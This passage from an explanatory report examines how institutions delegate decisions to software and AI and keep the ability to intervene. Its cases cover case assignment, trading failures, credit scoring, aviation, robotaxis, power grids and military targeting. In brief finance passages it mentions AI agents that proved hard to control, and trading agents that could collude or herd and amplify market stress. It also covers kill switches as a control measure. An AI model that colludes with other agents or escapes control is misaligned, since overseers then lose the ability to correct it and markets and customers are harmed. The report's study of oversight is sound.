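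The managers did better than the algorithm. Analysts with managers' lists completed about 40% of cases on time, and using the algorithm reduced this by five percentage points, or one on-time completion in eight. The gap widened as the backlog grew. Fines and appeals were no different, so the analysts with managers' lists did not seem to be finishing more cases by doing worse work.

Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not match complexity to experience. It had no data on how well analysts wrote or how reliable they were under pressure, which managers had learned from working with them. It even drew up lists for 34 analysts whom the agency had not yet hired. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to this missing knowledge, but the algorithm also evened out workloads, which makes the effect of the missing knowledge harder to isolate. The agency was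 hiring dozens of temporary staff at the time, so knowing individual analysts may have mattered more than usual.

The trial separately tested a less intrusive use of the software. In some cases, the software suggested a completion date for each stage, which analysts could ignore. These dates raised on-time completion by about four percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. The agency could therefore benefit from the software's scheduling while still letting managers choose who did the work.

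Managers kept assigning cases to some analysts throughout the trial, so the agency could compare the two methods and still had people who knew how to do the job. If it had moved everyone to the algorithm at once, the 35% completion rate might have looked like the result of a difficult year.

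## Banking and markets: decisions made faster than people can review them

Peru's environmental agency was able to spend half a year comparing its algorithm with its managers, but in a stock market, faulty software can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour.

Financial firms delegate three kinds of decision: individual trades, decisions about customers' loans and payments, and decisions about where to invest and how to vote as a shareholder. People have very different amounts of time to review them. Software can send thousands of orders a second, too many for anyone to approve each one, and a bank has to accept or block a card payment while the customer waits. But a bank can take a day over a loan, and a fund often has weeks to decide how to vote, so people could review every loan and vote if firms were willing to pay for it.

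### How software trades without approval

A person often decides on a trade as a whole, such as selling 100,000 shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so software splits this "parent order" into small "child orders" and chooses when and where to send each one. If it sends 500 child orders in 20 minutes, a person approving each one would have an average of 2.4 seconds per order. In practice, the person approves only the parent order. Other programs also choose what to buy and sell, and people set only the strategy and its limits.

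### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives 30 September that year as the date of their final findings.

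US regulators concluded that one large sale had triggered the flash crash of May 6, 2010. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader sold 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, to protect an existing holding of shares. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion. The trader could have managed the sale personally but used an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

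Suppose the market trades 40,000 contracts in one minute and the algorithm sells 3,600 in the next. If other firms panic and volume doubles to 80,000, the algorithm sells 7,200, even though the extra trading comes from people trying to get out. A trader watching the price might have slowed down, but the algorithm sped up because it was programmed to treat high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more.

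In lessons reprinted in *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), the regulators warned that high trading volume does not reliably indicate liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. They also found that selling programs and other firms' trading algorithms can together drain liquidity quickly. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, important participants withdrew from the market, and some securities then traded at absurd prices. The investigators also examined other possible causes, so the algorithm may not explain the whole crash.

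### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for the system that split orders into smaller ones. The code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

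When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server responded to the switch in the old way and started Power Peg. This function originally sent smaller "child" orders until the "parent" order they came from was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

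Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes of trading during which its staff were looking for the cause. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its unwanted positions.

Knight's staff had more than 45 minutes of warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the Power Peg error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Senior employees also saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the relevant limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one had come from.

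Technicians then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to start Power Peg as well. The technicians had the formal authority to disconnect the system from the market at any time, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so, and they lacked the information they needed to decide well.

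Neither of these failures required AI. Both systems followed fixed instructions, and SEC investigators could trace Knight's loss to one server and a few old changes to the code. A system that has learned its behaviour from data could be harder to diagnose, so a firm could lose more money while its staff looked for the fault.

### What circuit breakers restore

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. The halt gives people time to find out what is happening, cancel orders and decide whether to buy. At Knight's average rate of loss, a halt after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $51 million.

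A circuit breaker that responds only to the market as a whole could have missed Knight's failure. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out. But in 37 individual stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

A limit inside the firm could have worked even faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not connected it to a system that could block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic limit would have stopped the orders after about a second, before anyone could have read an alert.

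People regain some control over fast trading by setting limits in advance and letting a machine halt trading when a limit is reached. The limits have to be loose enough to allow ordinary trading but tight enough to prevent large losses. A halt doesn't change the software, so unless someone corrects it before trading resumes, the same program will produce the next orders.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that the Bank was considering similar measures for AI. These were circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse (CNA, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has since called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). But switching off every AI trader would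 remove buyers as well as sellers, and part of what went wrong in 2010 was that firms withdrew from the market.

### How a credit score becomes a decision

Lending involves no such rush, and the loan officer lost her effective authority for a different reason. A credit score typically represents the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Suppose that a loan earns the bank £600 if the customer repays and costs it £6,000 if she does not. If her chance of defaulting is p, the bank can expect to make:

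600(1 − p) − 6,000p

The expected profit is zero when p is about 9.1%. A bank that lends whenever it expects a profit will accept everyone below that figure and refuse everyone above it. The loan officer then has nothing to decide, unless she knows something relevant that the score leaves out. Her managers choose the cutoff, and whoever produces the score chooses which facts about a person to include.

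Under the SCHUFA judgment, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same score might therefore be a decision at a bank that almost never departs from it and only information at a bank that often does. Regulators would need each lender's override rate to tell the two apart, and even those rates would miss some of the score's influence, as they did with the bail judges.

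Credit-scoring software can make lending more consistent. Two applicants with identical records get the same answer, whereas unrelated cases have swayed some judges. But the software also repeats its mistakes. If it counts transfers to savings as debt repayments, every applicant who saves that way looks like a worse risk, while a careless loan officer would make that mistake only in some of her own files.

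### Fraud checks that people could not do

The case for delegation is stronger in fraud detection. Suppose that a bank handles a million payments a day and a person needs five minutes to check one. Checking them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. If software flags one payment in 200, about 52 people can check the flagged ones. Without the software, the bank would let most payments through unchecked, so delegation takes few decisions away from people.

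Some mistakes are also easy to reverse. If the software wrongly blocks a payment, the customer can ring the bank and have it released, though recovering money from a thief is much harder.

A senior regulator told Parliament that financial crime costs Britain roughly £15 billion a year, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms rated action against fraud and money laundering among the areas where AI helped them most. These ratings are the firms' own opinions and do not show how much fraud the software prevented.

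### How much British firms delegate

That survey, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered 118 firms and appeared in November 2024. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of that 55% were semi-autonomous, with people involved in critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

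The two regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, of whom 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The mix of firms had changed, so some of the rise from 75% may not be real growth. A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, and could report more than one type:

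- 80% had agents that supported decisions made by people.
- 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules.
- 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions.
- 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The 2% in this survey is a share of firms, while the 2% in 2024 was a share of uses, so the matching figures do not show that autonomy has not changed. Neither figure measures how many decisions software makes. One system can make millions, as Knight's did while following fixed rules. A firm can therefore delegate many decisions to software without having any agent that counts as broadly autonomous in the survey.

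The survey suggests firms are holding back where mistakes would be most serious. No more than 9% used agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

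By contrast, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. "Autonomy" may mean different things in the two surveys. An agent that can act within fixed rules has some autonomy, but far less than the kind that only two of the British firms reported.

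Firms commonly review AI systems and require human approval before using them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Checks are less common afterwards, and DIGIT reports that only about half of the firms in the detailed survey had continuous monitoring or periodic reviews. Knight had also reviewed its controls before its failure and judged them adequate. The survey relies on what firms told their own regulators, and the published figures do not show how often people refuse approval.

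Breeden doubts that human approval can remain the main safeguard. In her speech *Agents of change*, she said she expects agents to trade, shop and make payments at greater scale and speed. CNA quotes her as saying that a person in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic". Regulators are also adopting agents. The FCA is building one to help supervise about 9,000 small firms, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The Bank's chief technology officer said it already had 2,000 agents for its 5,800 employees and expected to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*.

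### When many firms use the same supplier

A rejected borrower can usually try another bank, which protects her if the banks make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five banks wrongly refuses 5% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same reliable borrower is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. If all five use the same score and cutoff, it is 5%. The borrower then loses the benefit of a second opinion, even though no bank has become less accurate. Real lenders fall between these extremes, since they use some of the same information and add some of their own.

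British financial firms increasingly buy their AI from outside, and a few suppliers provide much of what it runs on. The two surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA, with the later figures taken from DIGIT and Lewis Silkin, give these shares:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Systems important to the firm that came from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
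| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

The provider shares count how often firms named each company, not how many decisions depend on it, and the questions changed between the surveys.

Firms also know less about the systems they buy than about those they build. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. In 2026, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside. According to Legal 500, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances for the most important outside systems. A bank in this position can override a decision it disagrees with, but it may be unable to find out why the system keeps making the same mistake, or to correct it.

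Changing supplier may also be difficult. Firms described many of their cloud services as critical and hard to replace, but Lewis Silkin notes that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving, so how well they could switch if a service failed is largely unknown. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank took recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a warning against relying on a single provider of critical software.

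In markets, AI agents can cause trouble when many of them act alike, even if none makes a mistake. A fund may avoid a loss if its agent sells after bad news, but if a hundred agents built on similar models sell in the same second, they push the price down, and the lower price may lead them to sell again. The same could happen with bank deposits if customers' agents all moved money at once. Checking each firm's software separately would not reveal this risk. Business Quarter reports the Financial Policy Committee's view that such pressures could arise even when each system does what its owner intended, and that they could leave banks and regulators less time to respond.

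The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. It also cites recent incidents in which AI agents proved hard to control, both individually and in groups. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called in June for tighter safeguards on agents and has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. These warnings are about what could happen, and there is little evidence so far that AI agents have made a real market crisis worse. People also herd, and they caused bank runs long before software existed.

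The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on Project Logos, which simulates markets in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. The Bank of England also wants to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. If similar instructions turned out to be the cause, firms could easily vary them, but if the cause were the underlying models, firms would need a wider choice of suppliers than they seem to have now.

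### Investment decisions and shareholder votes

A portfolio manager decides which companies receive money, and whoever votes the shares helps decide who runs those companies. Delegation was common in finance before AI. Savers hand their money to a fund, which hires managers, who may rely on outside advisers. In a November 2026 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation" but argued that the danger of an agent's aims differing from those of the person it acts for is an old one, according to Legal 500. He did not ask for new regulations, but he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

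Shareholder voting would be easy to delegate even though it is slow. If a fund owns shares in 2,000 companies and each puts ten proposals to a vote every year, the fund has 20,000 votes to cast. Two employees who each work 1,600 hours a year would have less than ten minutes for each vote, including the time to read about the company. Software that recommended how to vote would save them most of that work. They could still reject any recommendation, but they would seldom know enough about a proposal to do so.

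When a bank replaces its loan officers with software, it loses their implicit influence on its decisions, but its shareholders keep their votes. If the largest shareholders also followed software recommendations when voting, that explicit human check would weaken too. Several funds using the same software might then vote the same way at thousands of companies without having agreed to do so.

A fund could keep much of its authority at modest cost because it has more time to decide than a trader does. It might let software handle routine votes, such as reappointing an auditor, and have its employees study the 200 most important ones. At 16 hours each, these would take all of the two employees' time. The fund would still need to choose the 200 itself, unlike the loan officer, whose 20 files were flagged for her.

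## Transport and power: keeping the ability to run services by hand

Companies that run services such as air transport and power grids need enough fallback capacity to keep at least part of them going by hand if their software fails. An aircraft already in the air still has to land, and a power grid has to match supply to demand every second. By contrast, if a fund's voting software fails, its managers can miss a vote and catch up at the next meeting.

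### Why fallback capacity shrinks

Suppose an automated metro line runs 30 trains an hour. Human drivers need more space between trains, so the line could run only 12 an hour by hand. A round trip takes an hour, so that would take 12 drivers at a time. If the company has kept just eight trained drivers, it can run eight trains an hour (about 27% of normal service) for one eight-hour shift, or four an hour (about 13%) for a 16-hour day.

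The company loses the ability to run trains by hand if it stops training drivers because it rarely needs them, removes drivers' trackside signals to save on maintenance, or buys trains without driver's controls. The number of trains it can run by hand is limited by whichever of the three is scarcest, so training fifty more drivers would not help once the new trains arrived. The company might keep those trains for decades, whereas it could train drivers in months.

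### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 that night, the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin for error is small.

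The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The usual remedy is to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when it was probably too late to recover. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

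The engines worked throughout, the control surfaces responded to the pilots, and none of the speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute. But the co-pilots, whose training met the regulations, had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning.

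*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill loss, as Bainbridge's argument about automation would predict. However, the cause it quotes from the investigators is a lack of training, which would mean the pilots had never learned the skill. An internal Air France review had found some evidence of weak skills more widely at the airline, with flying ability sometimes poor among long-haul pilots and pilots trained from scratch.

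The cockpit's design also made the crew's job harder. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message to tell the pilots. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated the warning's input data as invalid. Lowering the nose could make the data valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. More practice at hand-flying might not have helped a crew overcome such a misleading signal.

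Airbus, Air France and the regulators already knew that ice could block the probes. They considered the risk under control partly because crews had a written procedure to follow if they lost their airspeed readings. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply it in earlier incidents, but BEA found that the system for learning from incidents had not detected this.

### What regulators ask of airlines

The investigators asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require pilots to regularly practise recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. They also wanted simulator training to include surprises, since pilots who know what is coming don't learn how they will react when startled.

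American rules now require airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022) from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. The FAA advises airlines, but does not require them, to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially entire flights. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports the number, which suggests that nobody knows how much practice is enough.

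Long flights carry extra pilots, as Flight 447 did, so that the crew can take turns resting. The FAA warns that some of these pilots may get too little practice.

European advice is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages hand-flying in training and, where feasible, on passenger flights, but advises airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude. EASA does not think the problem is serious enough for a binding safety directive. Yet its *Conversation Aviation* (2026) ranks aircraft upset, in which an aircraft enters an unintended and dangerous state, as the highest risk for airlines, and lists degraded manual flying skills among the factors that influence it.

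Both regulators have reason to limit how much hand-flying they encourage. EASA says automation has substantially improved flight safety by making routine procedures more precise, reducing opportunities for error and freeing pilots to monitor the flight. An airline that asks for more hand-flying therefore accepts slightly less precise routine flying so that its pilots are better prepared for the rare flights when something goes wrong. EASA suggests that airlines use recorded flight data to track the size of the resulting deviations.

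Some airlines may not know how well their pilots can fly by hand. In a survey of 23 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, 30% of respondents admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' skills in this area. That is only about seven airlines, but the respondents were in charge of training.

### How well pilots keep their skills

In the simulator study *Flying the Needles*, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand with only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who may make only two or three landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, who may make 16 or 17. Recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school did. The researchers could not assign pilots to long or short routes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

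In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. According to Werfelman (2015), the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They did worse at mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

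The two results can both be true, because a pilot may follow the correct path less exactly than she used to and still fly safely. Casner's study is small, but it fits what happened on flight 447, where the co-pilots never worked out that the aircraft had stalled. That failure resembles a loss of situation awareness more than poor handling, so handling practice alone would not fix it.

Accident records show that the moment when pilots take over from automation matters. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* cites a review in which more than 60% of investigated accidents involved errors in manual handling, often as the pilots were taking over. Because such a sample leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident, it can't show that automation made flying more dangerous.

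### What remote staff can do for driverless taxis

Unlike an airliner, which still has pilots in the cockpit, a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so companies rely on staff elsewhere. At some firms, these staff can control a vehicle remotely. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, "fleet response" staff answer queries that the vehicle's software sends in ambiguous situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

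On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 vehicles there, and several of its taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

The vehicles were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some vehicles waited in the road for a response and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the vehicles to pull over and brought them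 back to its depots in waves.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo had chosen how often its vehicles would request help and how many people would be available to provide it.

Remote staff also need a working connection to the vehicles. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power failure knocked out mobile networks too, and that hundreds of stopped taxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire. Waymo blames the backlog rather than lost connections. Hiring more staff would shorten a backlog, but it would not help a vehicle that cannot reach them.

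Even with a connection, staff who answer one vehicle at a time may not be able to clear a street. Some pictures from that Saturday show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, staff might have to move particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each one as independent. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

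Waymo says it has driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and has a record of improving road safety, but its account of the outage includes no crash figures to support the safety claim. Even a good average safety record would be weak evidence of how the fleet performs when every car has the same problem at once, because that rarely happens in ordinary driving.

### A queue of 600 vehicles

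In a hypothetical fleet of 600 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once every five hours, so the fleet makes 120 requests an hour. If each request takes three minutes to answer, that is 360 minutes of work an hour, which six people could handle if the requests arrived evenly. Requests won't arrive evenly, so a sensible company would employ a few more people to keep a queue from growing at busy times.

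Now all 600 ask at once. The requests amount to 1,800 minutes of work, or 30 hours. The time needed to clear them depends on how many people are on duty:

| Staff on duty | Time to clear 600 requests | Share of their time in use on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 hours | 100% |
| 15 | 2 hours | 40% |
| 60 | 30 minutes | 10% |
| 180 | 10 minutes | 3% |

To clear the queue in ten minutes, a company would have to employ 180 people, although six could do the work on almost all other days of the year.

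Two hours is also optimistic for the fifteen staff, because a vehicle soon reaches another dark signal after they answer its request. Suppose each vehicle drives for ten minutes between requests. Fifteen people can answer five requests a minute, so only five vehicles set off each minute, and about 50 of the 600 are moving at any time while the other 550 are stopped. Each vehicle spends 110 minutes of every two hours waiting or getting its answer, and the queue lasts until the power returns.

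The easiest solution is for the vehicles to request confirmation less often. If they did so at only one dark signal in 20, they would send about three requests a minute, which nine staff could handle, but the software would decide alone at the other 19. Waymo chose a similar remedy. It described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early days and said it was giving its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively".

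This may well be the safer policy, since a taxi stopped in a junction is also a hazard. But it means that when people could not keep up with the software, the company reduced the number of decisions that needed their input. Instead, a supervisor could issue a single instruction for all vehicles in the area to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and withdraw it if it caused trouble. This would keep the decision with a person and require little work.

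The fifteen staff are not a full fallback, because they help the software drive rather than replace it. If the company had to switch the software off, it would need a driver for each of its 600 vehicles, and people to take those drivers to where the vehicles had stopped.

### Which decisions a power grid automates

Grid operators gave their fastest decisions to machines long before machine learning. An alternating-current grid has to keep its frequency close to a fixed value, 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

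f × P ÷ 2E

where f is the frequency, P is the power lost and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. Take an invented grid at 50 hertz with 120 gigajoules of stored energy. If it loses 1.5 gigawatts, the frequency falls by about 0.31 hertz a second. With nothing to slow the fall, it would reach 49 hertz in 3.2 seconds, before an operator had finished reading the alarm.

Slower decisions leave more room for people. Practice varies from one grid to another, but the division of work typically looks like this:

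| Decision | Time available | Usual method | What operators can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | A fraction of a second | Fixed limits in a protective relay | Choose the limits beforehand, reconnect the line later |
| Correcting small imbalances | Seconds | Fixed control rules | Take manual control and instruct power stations directly |
| Choosing which power stations run | Minutes to a day | Mathematical optimisation based on forecasts | Change the schedule |
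| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Hours to days | Statistical models, including machine learning | Adjust the forecast or keep more power in reserve |

Machine learning has its clearest role in forecasting, where people have time to disagree with it. But a forecast can still settle a decision if nobody questions it early enough. Suppose software predicts 5 gigawatts of wind power for 6 p.m., and the only spare power station takes four hours to start. An operator who distrusts the forecast has until 2 p.m. to start the station. If she waits until 5 p.m., she can only buy power from a neighbouring grid or cut off customers.

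Operators can also rebuild a grid after a complete shutdown. They start the few power stations that need no outside electricity, then reconnect lines and customers in stages, often giving instructions by telephone. This requires staff who have rehearsed it and telephones that work during a power cut. It works best with a small number of large power stations. Ringing the owners of 10,000 home batteries, at a minute per call, would take one operator almost 167 hours. A grid that relied on such batteries would be impractical to run by hand, even if the software controlling them used only fixed rules.

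### Dependence on software and dependence on AI judgement

A service can depend heavily on software without depending on AI to make decisions. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its computer security software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. In India some airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand.

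No AI system had taken over the airlines' decisions. Staff knew who should board which aircraft and had the authority to let them on, but could not use their computers. Once technicians repaired the machines, staff could do everything they had done before. The autopilot on flight 447 also followed fixed rules, so that crash is evidence about skills and automation in general, not about AI judgement.

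When an institution depends on AI judgement, people can lose the ability to tell whether the AI's decisions are good, even while the system keeps running. A grid operator who has always accepted the wind forecast might not know what to use instead, even if all the equipment is working.

Spare computers, paper forms and releasing updates to a few machines first would have reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's mistake. These measures don't maintain people's skills, however. An airline could stock blank boarding passes and still have pilots who had never flown by hand at 35,000 feet. Similarly, the measures would not help an operator who doubts a forecast, because she needs recent practice in making her own and information that does not come from the same software.

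## The military: speed, rivalry and human judgement over force

A commander who approves an air strike needs independent information as much as the grid operator does, and may have very little time to consider it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took, though the commanders still made the decisions.

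### Advice and autonomous weapons

Armed forces use AI in two ways that raise different problems. A decision-support system analyses information and suggests, for example, a ranked list of targets or a route for a supply convoy, which a person can accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the four stages of delegation, a decision-support system recommends, while an autonomous weapon acts unless stopped or acts alone. Some warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond.

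Most of the political argument is about autonomous weapons. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models to develop them, and that the government briefly banned the company. But software that only gives advice can also strongly affect whom an army attacks. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues note that most military systems of this kind are still in development.

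### From data to strike

Practice varies between armies, but a decision to strike a target typically goes through six steps:

1. Data: drones, satellites, intercepted messages and informants supply information about an area.
2. Candidate: an analyst or a program picks out an object or person as a possible target.
3. Recommendation: staff or software rank the candidates and propose a weapon and a time.
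4. Legal review: a lawyer considers whether the target is a lawful one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
5. Approval: a commander accepts or rejects the strike.
6. Strike: a crew or a weapon carries it out, ideally after checking that nothing has changed.

Software speeds up the first three steps far more than the next two. Suppose a headquarters used to produce ten candidates a day. Its lawyer worked ten hours, so she had an hour for each. The commander spent an hour a day on approvals, or six minutes per strike. With new software, the headquarters produces 200 candidates a day. If nobody hires more lawyers, she now has three minutes for each, and the commander has 18 seconds. He can still say no, but he has little time to do more than confirm that the lawyer has signed.

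The number of mistakes rises even if the software is as accurate as the analysts were. If 5% of candidates are wrong, ten candidates a day contain one mistake every two days before any review, while 200 contain ten mistakes a day. To reduce that to one every two days, the lawyer and the commander would have to catch 95% of the mistakes, with a twentieth of the time for each file.

The gains in speed are large. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, and needed only twenty people where the older cell had needed more than two thousand. This leaves the corps with little fallback capacity, since twenty people could not do the same work by hand.

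Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza has led to a dispute over whether officers exercised judgement or merely confirmed the system's output. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

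Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, much of the effective authority lay with whoever set that level, as it did with the head office that set the loan officer's cutoff. If the scores are accurate, a commander who accepts every candidate above 90% has accepted up to one mistake in ten before any analyst opens a file.

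### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military began planning an operation against a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

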